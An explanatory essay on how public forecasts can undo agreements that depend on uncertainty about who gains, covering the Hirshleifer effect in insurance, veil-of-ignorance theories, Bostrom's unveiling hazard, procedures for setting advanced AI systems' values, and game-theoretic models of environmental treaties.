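# How better prediction of outcomes can destroy agreements made under uncertainty

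## Agreements that depend on not knowing who will gain

Some agreements are possible only because the parties do not know which of them will gain. Insurance is the familiar example, but treaties, constitutional rules and plans for sharing the benefits of a new technology can also depend on this uncertainty. Better prediction threatens these agreements, so even an accurate forecast that is free and open to everybody can leave every party with worse prospects than before.

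Suppose two households each have $400,000, most of it in the value of their house. One of the two houses will burn down this year, at a cost of $300,000, and nobody can prevent the fire. Each household thinks the two houses are equally likely to burn. If they do nothing, one will end the year with $400,000 and the other with $100,000. If they agree now that the household that escapes the fire will pay half the other's loss, both will end the year with $250,000.

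The average is $250,000 either way, so a household that cared only about averages would have no reason to sign. Most households are risk-averse, meaning they prefer a sure sum to a gamble with the same average. Suppose, as textbooks often do, that a household's satisfaction grows with the square root of its wealth. If wealth is measured in thousands of dollars, satisfaction under the gamble is equally likely to be 20 (the square root of 400) or 10 (the square root of 100), for an average of 15. A sure $225,000 would give the same satisfaction, and economists call this sum the gamble's certainty equivalent. The gamble is each household's outside option, meaning what it gets without an agreement. Sharing the loss is worth $25,000 more to each household than the outside option, so the total surplus is $50,000.

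Suppose a reliable forecast shows both households, before they sign, that the first house will burn. The second household will refuse the agreement, because it would get $250,000 instead of a certain $400,000. No other split would persuade it to share, because the first household has nothing to offer in return. The forecast changes neither the fire nor the households' combined wealth, but it eliminates the gain from sharing risk. Economists call this loss of risk sharing the Hirshleifer effect. If offered the forecast beforehand, both households should decline it, because it replaces a sure $250,000 with a gamble that each values at $225,000. A forecast that only shifted the odds would leave some gain from sharing, but the household at greater risk would get worse terms.

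The sharing agreement benefits both households when judged ex ante, before anyone knows the outcome, but ex post, once the outcome is known, it has cost one of them $150,000 and brought nothing back. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), a paper on bargains that people might strike before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, separates regret over such a loss from the more serious regret of having reasoned poorly. Everyone who buys insurance knows that it may look like wasted money in hindsight. A party has grounds to call the deal a mistake only if it comes to see that its reasoning was poor when it signed, however things turned out.

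The forecast in the example was public information, since both households had it and each knew that the other had it. Private information, which only one party has, undermines agreements in a different way. If only the first household knew that its house would burn, it would be eager to sign, and the second might refuse because it suspected this. In a large market the result is adverse selection, in which people who privately know that they are high risks buy more cover, prices rise, and people at low risk drop out. Either kind of information can end insurance entirely. Disclosure can solve the problem when the information is private, but it ended the deal between the two households.

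### Imagined ignorance and real uncertainty

Moral philosophers have long used this kind of ignorance too, but to model impartial judgement. In 1953 the economist John Harsanyi proposed that a judgement about how to arrange society is impartial when the person making it does not know which position he will occupy. *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics* (Mongin, 2001) traces how this led Harsanyi to a utilitarian conclusion. Harsanyi treated ignorance as an equal chance of landing in each position, and a rational person facing equal chances will choose the arrangement with the highest average welfare. Mongin finds neither the step from impartiality to ignorance nor the step from ignorance to equal chances logically compelling, and thinks the second is especially easy to attack.

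John Rawls gave the device its usual name, the veil of ignorance. *A Theory of Justice* describes a "purely hypothetical situation" in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their class, their talents or even what they consider a good life. They keep general knowledge, including economics and psychology, but know no particular facts about themselves or their society, because Rawls thought that people who know they are powerful will bargain accordingly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* calls this a "thick" veil and contrasts it with the "thin" one in Harsanyi's account, where the chooser knows everybody's desires and circumstances but not which person he is.

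Neither Harsanyi nor Rawls supposed that anyone is actually ignorant. Anyone can enter Rawls's original position at any time by reasoning as if certain facts were unavailable, so no forecast can undermine it. A woman who learns that she will die rich can still ask what she would have chosen had she not known. But because the agreement is only imagined, it binds nobody, as the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected. The encyclopedia defends Rawls on the grounds that the thought experiment serves to work out what justice requires, and that he never meant it to create obligations. The two households, however, want an actual contract, so their ignorance has to be real.

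The economist James Buchanan, working with Gordon Tullock and later with Geoffrey Brennan, built a theory of constitutions on the ignorance people actually have, which he and Brennan called a veil of uncertainty. People choosing a rule that will apply to many cases over many years cannot easily tell how it will affect them, even though they know who they are. A dairy farmer will fight a cut in the support price of milk, but he might accept a general rule against political interference in any price, because its net effect on him is much harder to work out. Buchanan's standard example, according to *Magna Carta Club*, a series of posts by the economist Bryan Caplan, was liability for accidents. Hardly anyone knows whether they will cause an accident or be hurt in one, so nearly everyone can judge a liability rule on its merits.

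Caplan doubts that there is much real uncertainty about who will gain when constitutional rules are chosen. In the same series, he argues that most of these rules permanently lock in political advantages that somebody already holds, citing evidence from the US Constitution. Econlib's *Rules for Non-Radicals*, a sympathetic review of Brennan and Buchanan's book on the subject, accepts that uncertainty widens the scope for agreement on rules but leaves open whether it does so enough to produce the unanimity their theory requires. If Caplan is right, better prediction would destroy fewer constitutional agreements than Buchanan's account implies, because the parties to most constitutions could already see who would win.

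Lawmakers can also deliberately create uncertainty. *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law* (Vermeule 2001) distinguishes two ways of doing so. A rule can keep decision-makers from knowing who they are, as in Rawls's thought experiment, or only from knowing who will gain. Real constitutions mostly rely on the second kind of uncertainty, because officials know who they are. For example, a stock market regulator who has put her savings in a blind trust cannot tell whether a decision will make her richer. Delay can have a similar effect. Under the Twenty-Seventh Amendment, a change in congressional pay takes effect only after the next election of representatives, so a member who votes for a raise cannot be sure of collecting it. At the Constitutional Convention, some delegates argued that the framers should weigh the interests of all classes and of large and small states alike, since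 their descendants would end up scattered among them.

### When the forecast arrives

The effect of a forecast depends on what stage the agreement has reached. Before the parties sign, it can prevent the deal, as it did for the two households. Forethought makes the same point with the example of insuring a house against lightning. The owner and the insurer can both improve their prospects by making a deal before lightning strikes, but afterwards they have nothing to trade.

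After signing an agreement, a party may be tempted to leave if a forecast shows that it will lose. Suppose the households have signed, and the second then learns that it will owe $150,000 and receive nothing. If a court will enforce the contract, the agreement is binding, meaning that the parties will carry it out even after one of them learns that it would gain by leaving. States have no such court above them. Forethought considers a treaty in which the United States and China agree to divide future resources while neither knows which of them would otherwise win a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let one actor dominate all others. Once either country became confident of winning, it would have a strong reason to abandon the treaty, and sanctions or a damaged reputation would hardly deter a country that expected to dominate everyone who might punish it. Individuals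 can usually rely on courts, though Forethought doubts that courts would enforce a promise to hand over income from a windfall that nobody has yet received.

Weak enforcement after signing can also prevent an agreement from being signed, even before any forecast exists. A party that expects a later forecast to reveal who will gain, and doubts that the other side will then keep its word, may see no point in signing.

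Once the second household has paid and the first has rebuilt, a forecast can no longer affect their contract, even if a model could have predicted in January which house would burn. But such a model may affect next year's contract a good deal.

### The unveiling hazard

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this harm an unveiling hazard. His *Information Hazards* (2011) catalogues the ways true information can do damage, and notes that some markets and social policies work only while everyone is behind a veil of ignorance, so information that removes the ignorance can undermine them. The phrase comes from Rawls, whose veil is hypothetical, but the ignorance in Bostrom's examples is mostly real, so they belong with Brennan and Buchanan's uncertainty. Bostrom classes the harm caused by private information separately, as an information asymmetry hazard.

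Bostrom starts with insurance and then turns to politics. Wealthy people might support a social safety net less if they were certain that they, their children and their grandchildren would never need it. Support for free speech and minority rights might weaken if most people were sure they would never belong to a persecuted minority or hold an opinion that a censor wanted to silence. Bostrom credits the philosopher Gregory Kavka with a similar point, and with the suggestion that intense conflict would follow if people could know in advance that a policy would hurt them.

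Two more of Bostrom's examples fit the category less well. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players gain by continuing to cooperate, but each does better in any single round by cheating. They may cooperate as long as they do not know when the game will end. If they learn the number of rounds, each has reason to cheat in the last one, therefore also in the one before it, and so on back to the first. This knowledge can end their cooperation without showing either player that it is the loser. Bostrom also includes developments that would discourage research by making trade secrets and other intellectual property easier to steal. That case is more about the loss of secrecy than about anyone discovering whether they gain or lose from a bargain. The household contract, the safety net and minority rights are better examples of agreement under uncertainty, because people support these arrangements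 while they might need them and stop when they know they will not.

Bostrom notes that if insurance only reduced uncertainty about the future, a perfect forecast would make it impossible but also unnecessary, and nobody would be harmed. He thinks harm arises because insurance also redistributes money from the fortunate to the unfortunate, among selfish people who join because they do not know which they will be. A forecast spares the two households the suspense, but the first still loses $300,000 and now bears the whole loss. A forecast can replace insurance without harm only when the loss consists of worry or when a warning lets people avoid it. Bostrom expressly sets aside the question of how often unveiling does serious harm, and his political examples are conjectures about what people would do, unsupported by measurements.

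### Agreeing on a procedure for an AI system's values

Decisions about what advanced AI systems should value may have the same structure. An AI value procedure is a process fixed in advance to determine which values an AI system will act on. It might be a vote, a deliberating panel or an extrapolation of human wishes. Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is an example of the last, in which an AI would act on what people would agree they wanted if they knew more and had reflected longer. People who disagree about values might accept such a procedure as insurance, giving up some chance that their own values will prevail in exchange for protection against a rival's values prevailing completely. They might also accept it out of mutual optimism, each side expecting the procedure to decide in its favour.

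Forethought describes a similar procedure on a small scale. Two people are both unsure whether there are objective moral facts, and one of them cares much more than the other about having resources if there are. They agree that she will receive a payment from the other person if the answer turns out to be yes, and make one if it turns out to be no. They choose a future AI model as arbiter, fix the wording of the question and the date, and require the model to pass tests of fairness and rigour first. The arbiter may decide for either of them or declare the deal void. Forethought concedes that the two would end up negotiating over the choice of model and prompt. It hopes they can settle the terms while the answer is still unknown, but this depends on neither of them being able to work out what a candidate model would conclude.

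Most people would prefer a fair procedure to what would happen without an agreement. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* points out that the first project to build AGI would have to choose a constitution for it, and that the most obvious approach would leave ultimate authority with the project's governing board. Everyone who does not expect to sit on that board has something to gain from an agreed procedure. A reliable forecast of the procedure's verdict could show those it would go against that they no longer stand to gain, or show the eventual board that it would do better without the procedure.

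Better prediction may also make agreements easier to reach. An insurer that could not estimate how many houses burn in a year could not set a premium, and a household that could not estimate its risk would not know what to pay. Vermeule warns that a veil of ignorance deprives decision-makers of useful information as well as the temptation to favour themselves, and that it can reduce their motivation to act at all. People are also seldom equally ignorant. In the 1990s, as Forethought recounts, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people, struggling with hyperinflation and unfamiliar with shares, sold theirs almost at once for trivial sums, and a small number of insiders became extremely rich. Better information about what the vouchers would be worth might have protected the sellers.

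Rawls let his parties know how economies work but not their own place in one, and a similar distinction may matter in real agreements. People can insure one another more easily if they know how many houses will burn, but they will stop doing so if they know whose. A forecast about a treaty or an AI value procedure will often include both how much there is to gain from agreement and who will gain it. Its effect on the agreement depends on which kind of information matters more, and on whether the parties can have the useful part without the part that gives them a reason to leave.

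## Insurance theory: why a public forecast can remove the gains from a deal

The Hirshleifer effect is named after the economist Jack Hirshleifer, whose *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971) compares what advance knowledge is worth to one person with what it is worth to society as a whole. The paper challenged the usual view that inventors earn too little because others copy their discoveries. Hirshleifer pointed out that inventors are also the first to know how prices will move. Eli Whitney, for example, spent years trying to enforce his patent on the cotton gin, when he could have speculated in land suitable for cotton.

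Hirshleifer first considered foreknowledge, his term for early news of something that time will reveal anyway, such as next year's weather. In his example, everyone has 100 units of corn now. Next year has a 60% chance of being good, which would give each person 200 units, while a bad year would give each person 80. People can trade claims on next year's corn but cannot store or plant any. Economists call this pure exchange. If one person secretly learns that next year will be good, he can sell his claim on bad-year corn, which he alone knows to be worthless, and buy another 133 units for the good year. His gain comes entirely from other people's losses. If everybody hears the same news, nobody will buy claims on a bad year, prices adjust at once, and everyone eats what they would have eaten anyway. Hirshleifer concluded that the community should pay nothing for such an announcement.

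The news is useless in this example only because everyone owns the same things and so has no reason to insure anyone else. It becomes harmful when people's holdings differ. A farmer whose land does well in wet years and one whose land does well in dry years would both like to swap part of their harvests. An announcement before they swap makes one of them rich and the other poor, and neither knows beforehand which. This adds a gamble that risk-averse people don't want, and Hirshleifer concluded that they would pay a well-informed outsider to keep quiet until they had traded. According to *The Value of Information with Heterogeneous Agents and Partially Revealing Prices* (Hatchondo, 2005), the economist Jacques Drèze had already noticed that information could have negative value, and Hirshleifer worked the idea into a model of a whole market.

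### How much of the surplus a forecast removes

Suppose two households, A and B, have 100 each, and exactly one of them will lose 64. Utility (satisfaction) is again the square root of wealth. Without a deal, each household has an even chance of ending up with 100 or 36. Its expected utility is the average of 10 and 6, which is 8, so its certainty equivalent is 8 squared, or 64. Together the households will have 136 whichever one takes the loss, so if they pool their wealth and split it equally, each is sure to have 68. The surplus from the deal is 136 minus the two certainty equivalents, or 8.

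Now suppose that before they sign, a public forecast puts the probability that A will be the loser at *q*. Without a deal, A's expected utility is 6*q* + 10(1 − *q*), or 10 − 4*q*, and B's is 6 + 4*q*. Squaring these gives the two certainty equivalents, so:

surplus = 136 − (6 + 4*q*)² − (10 − 4*q*)²

This simplifies to 32*q*(1 − *q*). Statisticians use *q*(1 − *q*) to measure how uncertain a yes-or-no event is, so in this example the gain from a deal is proportional to the uncertainty that remains after the forecast.

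| Probability that A loses (*q*) | A's certainty equivalent | B's certainty equivalent | Surplus | Value to each household before the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 | 64 | 8 | 68 |
| 0.75 | 49 | 81 | 6 | 67.0 |
| 0.9 | 41.0 | 92.2 | 2.88 | 65.5 |
| 1 | 36 | 100 | 0 | 64 |

The last column gives the certainty equivalent of each household's prospects before the forecast, when it knows how accurate the forecast will be but not which household it will favour. This assumes that the households divide the remaining surplus equally after the forecast. At *q* = 0.75, for example, B would get 84 and A 52, the same as they would get from insurance at a fair price. A forecast that is right three times in four therefore costs each household about 1, even though they still make a deal. Each would pay up to 4 to prevent a perfect forecast.

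The households lose much more if they cannot adjust the terms. If they will consider only an equal pool, perhaps because anything else seems unfair, B will refuse it once *q* passes about 0.56, where (6 + 4*q*)² exceeds 68. Each household then loses 4 from a forecast that is right only 60% of the time, as much as it would from a perfect one. With adjustable terms, each would lose about 0.15 from the same forecast.

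Unequal deals remain possible at any *q* below 1, but A has to accept worse terms as *q* rises. When *q* is close to 1, the two parties have so little to gain that small costs can prevent a deal. If drawing up the contract costs 3 in total, it is no longer worth doing once *q* reaches about 0.9.

Gottardi and Rahi (2007), in *Value of Information in Competitive Economies with Incomplete Markets*, use budgets to explain how a forecast can remove the gains from a deal. Before the forecast, a trader has a single budget and can give up wealth in one outcome to get more in another. Afterward, he has a separate budget for each possible forecast and cannot move wealth between them. Here, A and B each promise to pay if the other suffers the loss. Once a forecast rules out a loss for B, A's promise is worth nothing, and A has no other way to pay for B's.

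This reasoning applies well beyond the example with two households and square roots. The statistician David Blackwell called one signal more informative than another if adding random noise to the first could produce the second. In *Blackwell's Ordering and Public Information*, Campbell (2002) proves that more public information in this sense always lowers welfare when we consider every arrangement people could carry out, not only those that competitive markets produce. People can carry out an arrangement if there are enough resources for it and everyone is still willing to take part after hearing the news. For any arrangement possible with the better forecast, people would have preferred in advance some arrangement possible with the worse one. In *Implementation and Orderings of Public Information*, Campbell extends the analysis to people with private information and finds that better public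 signals shrink the set of achievable outcomes, provided those signals carry no information about what individuals privately know.

Competitive markets are harder to generalise about, because a forecast also changes prices, and the change may favour somebody. Schlee (2001), in *The value of information in efficient risk-sharing arrangements*, shows that better information makes everyone worse off if the market behaves as though one person owned all the wealth. According to Hatchondo, Schlee finds that information typically also makes everyone worse off if total wealth is not at risk, or if some traders are indifferent to risk. The two households meet the first of these conditions, since they will have 136 between them whichever suffers the loss. An economist who models society as a single person will miss the harm because, as Schlee notes, that person would be indifferent to the forecast.

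### Signing before the forecast

If the households sign a binding contract for the equal pool before the forecast, each is sure to have 68 whatever the forecast is. Hirshleifer thought this order more realistic, because people trade all the time and have usually adjusted to what they know before new information arrives. He used the harmful case, in which the news comes before any trade, mainly to show the effects of public information.

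The households can also insure against the forecast itself. If they know that a forecast with 75% accuracy is coming, they can agree that whichever household gets the better forecast will immediately pay the other 16. They then insure against the loss at the new odds. That insurance alone would give the favoured household 84 and the other 52, so after the payment each has 68. The first contract is settled as soon as the forecast comes out, which is useful if long-running promises are hard to enforce, although the favoured household still has to hand over 16 just after getting good news.

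Hatchondo describes some evidence that people use the time before an announcement to protect themselves. Since 1994 the US Federal Reserve has normally announced interest rate decisions on dates known in advance, but it cut rates without warning in January and April 2001. Banerjee and Seccia, whom Hatchondo cites, found unusually heavy trading in interest rate futures on the day before scheduled meetings, but not before the two surprise cuts. They concluded that the surprises may have done harm by giving people no chance to insure. Trading volume alone isn't enough to show this, because some of the buyers may have been betting rather than insuring.

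Both sides could agree to change even a binding contract if the news gave them each a reason to. Standard theory rules this out when the parties have already reached an efficient arrangement, began with the same beliefs and revise them by Bayes' rule, the usual formula for learning from evidence. *Inertial Updating with General Information* (2025) gives an example in which people revise their beliefs in another way. Alice and Bob would each have 5 units of a good in any of three possible states of the world. After a vague public signal that they interpret differently, Alice swaps this for 5.30 units in one state and 4.81 in each of the others, with Bob taking the other side. Both expect to gain from this bet, but they have given up full insurance to make it.

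### When a party can walk away

If the households sign first and a perfect forecast then shows that B is safe, B gains 32 by leaving the pool, since it will have 100 instead of 68. It will stay only if leaving costs at least that much. To arrange this, each household could deposit 32 with a third party and forfeit the deposit if it left. Without a deposit or a court to enforce the agreement, signing first would achieve nothing.

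People who will need one another's help again can do better, because anyone who leaves gives up that future help. Denderski and Stoltenberg (2017), in *Risk Sharing With Private and Public Information*, model a large group of households in this position. In each period, a household's income is high or low with equal probability, and households with high incomes are supposed to support the rest. Any household can leave at any time and keep its whole income, but it can never return. Each household also receives a public signal about its income in the next period.

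Good news about future income makes leaving more attractive to a high-income household, because it is less likely to need help soon. The others can keep it in the arrangement only by letting it contribute less. Bad news makes a high-income household willing to contribute more, but this increase is smaller than the reduction after good news. A household with good news is already consuming more, so each extra unit of consumption is worth less to it and it takes more units to persuade it to stay. More accurate public signals therefore reduce the support that reaches low-income households, even if nobody leaves.

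This result can reverse when households also have private signals. In the main version of the model, payments cannot depend on news that only one household has, so the terms must be good enough to keep a high-income household whose private signal is favourable. Suppose that signal is right 90% of the time, and the public signal improves from 50% accuracy, which is useless, to 80%. A good public signal then raises the household's confidence in another high income from 90% to about 97%, while a bad one lowers it to about 69%. Households that receive the bad public signal become much more willing to contribute, and those that receive the good one become only slightly less willing, so total support can increase. If the private signals were useless, the same improvement would raise or lower a household's confidence by 30 percentage points, and the harmful effect would be stronger.

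Denderski and Stoltenberg prove that better public signals help once private signals are accurate enough, as long as some insurance is possible and the threat of leaving limits what high-income households contribute. Their proof covers contracts that depend only on current income and signals. They find the same pattern in two-period calculations where contracts also depend on the past, but they have to assume that people keep their promises in the second period, because nobody would share anything if people could leave then too. A one-off deal such as the two households' pool therefore needs some outside enforcement.

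Denderski and Stoltenberg apply the model to small countries insuring one another against falls in national income, since no higher authority can hold them to a contract. In their data on 70 countries, those with middling economic statistics share less risk than those with either good or poor ones. They attribute this mainly to differences in secrecy, which they infer from the model because they cannot observe it. They estimate that risk sharing would improve ten times as much if governments published what they privately know about their own prospects as it would with better forecasts from the International Monetary Fund. In an earlier version, *On Positive Value of Information in Risk Sharing* (2015), they estimate that better public data in developing countries would bring gains of up to 0.83% of annual consumption there and up to 0.26% in industrial countries. All these estimates depend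 heavily on how much governments are hiding.

### When a forecast adds to the gains

In the examples so far, people could only share the loss. Hirshleifer dropped this restriction by letting each person give up one unit of corn now to grow 2.5 units for either a good year or a bad one. Without news, everyone plants for the bad year. If a public announcement shows that the year will be good, they all plant for the good year instead and have 202.5 units rather than 200. Because these people are identical, they had not insured one another, so the announcement takes no insurance away. Hirshleifer wrote that where people differ, one has to weigh the gain from better planting against the extra risk to each person's wealth.

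*The Two Faces of Information*, by Gaballo and Ordonez, combines both effects of public information in one model, where people have no insurance contracts but can spread risk by trading. Public information helps people protect themselves against shocks but makes the risk harder to trade away. The paper derives the conditions under which trading protects people better than their own precautions do. Under those conditions, public information does harm even if it is free and precise.

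Suppose a perfect forecast reaches the two households before they can sign, and the threatened household uses the warning to reduce its loss. The forecast benefits the households ex ante if the warning saves more than about 6.2 of the 64. If it saves 20, one household ends up with 100 and the other with 56, and this prospect is worth a sure 76.4 to each of them beforehand. They would do better still by signing first and then getting the forecast, because pooling would give each of them 78. The contract would have to oblige the threatened household to act on the warning, since that household would bear only half of any loss it failed to prevent.

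The effect of information also depends on whether a market for the risk already exists. *The value of information in production economies* (2001) considers risk-averse consumers and risk-neutral producers. More information is always valuable if they have no market for sharing risk, but it may make everyone worse off if they have one, at least for a standard family of utility functions that includes the square root. Eckwert and Zilcha (2003), in *Incomplete risk sharing arrangements and the value of information*, call the gain from better decisions the Blackwell effect and weigh it against the Hirshleifer effect. According to Hatchondo, they find that information about risks people cannot trade always has positive value.

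Forecasts can also improve insurance directly when markets are incomplete, meaning that people cannot buy cover against every possible outcome. In the 2012 version of their paper, Gottardi and Rahi give an example with two traders and two risks, each of which helps one trader and hurts the other. The traders have two assets, which cover most of the first risk but none of the second. If the first risk would do 9 units of harm uninsured and the second 1, and trading the assets reduces the first to 0.9, total harm is 1.9. A forecast of the first risk before trading raises the total to 9, because the traders can no longer insure that risk, although they can now cover the second completely. A forecast of the second risk instead lowers the total to 1. The traders had no insurance against that risk anyway, and because the forecast cuts the possible outcomes from four to two, the two assets can now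 cover the first risk in full.

Gottardi and Rahi prove that in almost any economy with enough uninsurable risk, one change in information would benefit everyone and another would harm everyone. With two traders and two assets, the proof requires at least eight possible outcomes. The proof does not show which forecasts help, and they say that identifying them would take much stronger assumptions. They also show that after almost any change in information, a planner limited to the same assets could make everyone better off, whereas competitive trading often fails to.

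Information may also help when the parties begin with different beliefs. Suppose each household thinks it has a 60% chance of escaping the loss. Each then values having no deal at 8.4 squared, or 70.56, and refuses the 68 it would get from an equal pool. They would agree only to a much smaller transfer, with the household that escapes paying the other about 6 instead of 32. If each put its chances at 62.5% or higher, they would share nothing. A forecast that both trust could restore the full pool by showing that the odds are even. Optimism discourages agreement here because it is about what will happen without a deal, whereas mutual optimism about a procedure encourages agreement.

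In Hatchondo's own model, beliefs diverge because nobody can see how many traders are poor. Richer traders can bear risk more easily, so they ought to buy shares from poorer ones. But a poor trader takes her own poverty as a sign that many others are poor. When the share price is low, she assumes that they are selling because they cannot bear the risk, and concludes that the shares are a bargain. She is therefore reluctant to sell, while richer traders draw the opposite conclusion and are reluctant to buy. More precise private information brings their beliefs closer together and can restore the trade. If all traders received the same signals, Hatchondo notes, Schlee's result would apply and better information would make them worse off. Public information can also reduce adverse selection by revealing what only some traders knew.

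Differences of opinion can also make people pay for information that is not worth its cost. Hirshleifer's example is a horse race that costs $100 to stage and gives society $5 worth of knowledge about which horse is fastest. An owner who is convinced that his horse will win expects to make $90 from the race. That is too little for him to pay for it alone, but several such owners may be willing to share the cost, even though most of them will be wrong about their horses.

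## Treaty models: joining before or after countries learn their stakes

A forecast harmed the two households by destroying their insurance. In most economic models of environmental treaties, governments have no need for insurance because they care only about their average result, not about risk. A forecast can still do harm in these models by changing which countries join a treaty and how much pollution they cut.

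Kolstad (2003), in *Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, describes two opposing views. The political scientist Oran Young borrowed Brennan and Buchanan's idea of a veil of uncertainty and argued that countries agree more easily while nobody knows who will gain. The economist Richard Cooper concluded from the history of public health treaties that countries seldom cooperate until the benefits are clear. Economists have built models to find out when each view is right.

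### A treaty that nobody can enforce

When one country cuts its pollution, every country that shares the air benefits, so each would like the others to make the cuts. No court can hold states to a treaty, so its terms have to give them a reason to stay in. Economists call a treaty that does this self-enforcing.

In the standard model, countries first decide whether to join. The members then choose how much pollution to cut, or abate, so as to maximise their combined payoff, while each outsider considers only itself. Suppose each unit of abatement, wherever it takes place, is worth *b* to a country. Abating *x* units costs that country *x*²/2, so each unit costs more than the one before. Then:

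payoff = *b* × (total abatement by all countries) − *x*²/2

An outsider abates *b* units, because beyond that point another unit would cost it more than it gains. A member also counts the benefit to its fellow members, so the number of units it abates is the sum of all the members' values of *b*. If three countries each have a *b* of 2, each abates 2 units on its own but 6 under a treaty among all three.

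A group of members, or coalition, is stable if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining, assuming that no other country joins or leaves. When a country leaves, the others stay in the treaty but abate less, because they no longer count the leaver's benefit. This is the only penalty for leaving. Under the three-country treaty, total abatement is 18 units and each country's payoff is 2 × 18 − 18, or 18. If one country left, it would abate 2 units and the other two would abate 4 each, so its payoff would be 2 × 10 − 2, which is also 18.

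The coalition is therefore only just stable. Finus and Pintassilgo (2010), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, count it as stable by assuming that an indifferent country joins. A treaty among four such countries would not be stable, because each would get 32 by staying and 38 by leaving. In this model, a stable coalition never has more than three members, however many identical countries there are.

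### Three countries learn who benefits

Na and Shin (1998), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, compared negotiations before and after countries learn their stakes. In their model, three countries know the total benefit of abatement but not how it will be divided. Suppose one country will have a *b* of 1, another 2 and the third 3, and each country is equally likely to get any of these values. Before they learn which, each expects 2, so the calculation is the same as for three identical countries. All three join, and each expects a payoff of 18.

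Once they know who has which value, their payoffs look very different:

| | Low-benefit country (*b* = 1) | Middle country (*b* = 2) | High-benefit country (*b* = 3) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 5.5 | 10 | 13.5 | 29 |
| All three in the treaty | 0 | 18 | 36 | 54 |
| Leaving while the other two stay | 10.5 | 18 | 22.5 | 51 |

Under the treaty, each country still abates 6 units at a cost of 18. The low-benefit country gains only 18 from everyone's abatement, so its net payoff is zero and it will not join. The other two cannot sustain a treaty without it, because the middle country would get 9.5 from a two-country treaty and 10 from no treaty. Total abatement therefore falls from 18 units to 6, and the combined payoff falls from 54 to 29. This forecast makes the countries worse off on average, whereas the one given to the two households left their combined wealth unchanged.

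Learning does less damage to cooperation when countries differ less. In this model, two countries can sustain a treaty if the lower *b* is at least 71% of the higher one. With values of 1.5, 2 and 2.5, the top two countries would still cooperate. According to Finus and Pintassilgo's summary of the original model, learning leaves either a two-country coalition or none. Na and Shin conclude that countries should negotiate early, while they still look alike, and that better scientific information may have negative value to society.

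### News that arrives between joining and acting

Governments often join a treaty, learn more, and only then decide how much to do. For example, they adopted the Kyoto Protocol on climate change in 1997, but its targets applied to 2008–12. *Learning and international environmental agreements* (Kolstad and Ulph, 2008) compares three scenarios. With no learning, countries decide whether to join and how much to pollute before they know the facts. With partial learning, they decide whether to join, learn the facts, and then decide how much to pollute. With full learning, they know the facts before they decide whether to join.

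Partial learning does no harm in the three-country example. A country that stayed out would get 10.5, 18 or 22.5, depending on its *b*, for an average of 17. It expects 18 from joining, so all three join.

Finus and Pintassilgo extend the model to any number of countries, with values of *b* running from 1 up to the number of countries. Three countries form a coalition under no learning or partial learning. Under full learning, if there are at least four countries, only the two that benefit most do so. The expected combined payoffs for three and ten countries work out as follows:

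| | 3 countries | 10 countries |
|---|---|---|
| No treaty and no learning | 30 | 2,874 |
| Treaty with full learning | 29 | 3,607 |
| Treaty with partial learning | 54 | 4,268 |
| Treaty with no learning | 54 | 4,326 |
| Every country cooperates | 54 | 15,125 |

With ten countries, even the best of these treaties achieves only 12% of the possible gain from cooperation. Full learning halves this to 6%, almost entirely because the treaty has fewer members. The small difference between no learning and partial learning arises because countries that know their own benefits abate unequal amounts. Three countries acting alone will abate 2 units each if they don't know their benefits, at a total cost of 6. If they do know, they will abate 1, 2 and 3 units, which is the same total but costs 7.

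### When a worse problem means a smaller treaty

In Kolstad and Ulph's model, all countries turn out to have the same stakes, and each either pollutes or abates. Suppose there are twenty countries. Polluting gives a country a benefit of 1 and does either 0.1 or 0.5 of harm to every country, including itself, with equal probability. A country acting alone always pollutes, since it gains 1 and its own pollution costs it at most 0.5.

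A coalition will abate only if one country's pollution does its members a total harm of at least 1. That takes ten members if the harm to each is 0.1 but only two if it is 0.5. Any member beyond the minimum could leave without causing the others to resume polluting, so it would leave. A stable coalition therefore has exactly the minimum number of members, and the more pollution harms each country, the fewer countries belong to the treaty.

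Without learning, countries act on the average harm of 0.3, and four of them join. With full learning, ten join when abatement matters least and two when it matters most. Average membership rises to six, but the expected combined payoff falls from −80 to −86 because the treaty is small when abatement is most valuable. The payoff would be −100 with no treaty and zero if every country abated.

The result is even worse under partial learning, at −91. If one of four members left, the other three would keep abating whenever the harm turned out to be high. A country therefore loses less by leaving than it would under no learning, and membership shrinks to two.

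Partial learning can also produce a second stable coalition, large enough that its members abate whatever they learn, and this gives a better result than no learning or full learning. The larger coalition holds together only if the harm is very likely to be low. In *Uncertainty, Learning and International Environmental Agreements*, Ulph, Pintassilgo and Finus (2018) ran the model with 500,000 randomly chosen sets of values and found that low harm had to be about 98% likely, on average. Partial learning gave the best result in only 2% of cases, compared with 87% for no learning and 11% for full learning. These percentages depend on the range of values the economists chose, so they don't show how often real countries would be better off ignorant.

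*Uncertainty, Learning and Heterogeneity in International Environmental Agreements* (Kolstad and Ulph, 2011) extended the model to countries whose damages vary independently. Ulph and colleagues report that no learning again did best for a large majority of values, while partial learning did best for only a small proportion.

### The size of the benefits and their distribution

Finus and Pintassilgo (2009), in *The Role of Uncertainty and Learning for the Success of International Climate*, argue that learning does harm only in exceptional conditions. They distinguish uncertainty about how large the benefits of abatement are from uncertainty about who will receive them. In Na and Shin's model, countries know the total benefit but not their own shares.

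Suppose instead that three countries will all have a *b* of 1 or all have a *b* of 3. If they never learn which, each abates 6 units and expects a payoff of 18. If they learn, each abates 3 units when *b* is 1 and 9 units when *b* is 3, and the expected payoff rises to 22.5. All three cooperate whether or not they learn, because their interests are the same at either value of *b*. Learning prevents them from abating too much or too little, and it makes no difference whether they learn before or after they join.

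Kolstad and Ulph also studied uncertainty about the size of the stakes, and found that learning usually did harm. Finus and Pintassilgo trace the disagreement to Kolstad and Ulph's assumption that countries either pollute or abate. Countries with only these two options cannot adjust how much they abate, so learning the stakes mainly affects how many join the treaty, and fewer join when the problem is worse. Governments can usually choose how much to cut emissions, so models that allow this seem closer to climate policy.

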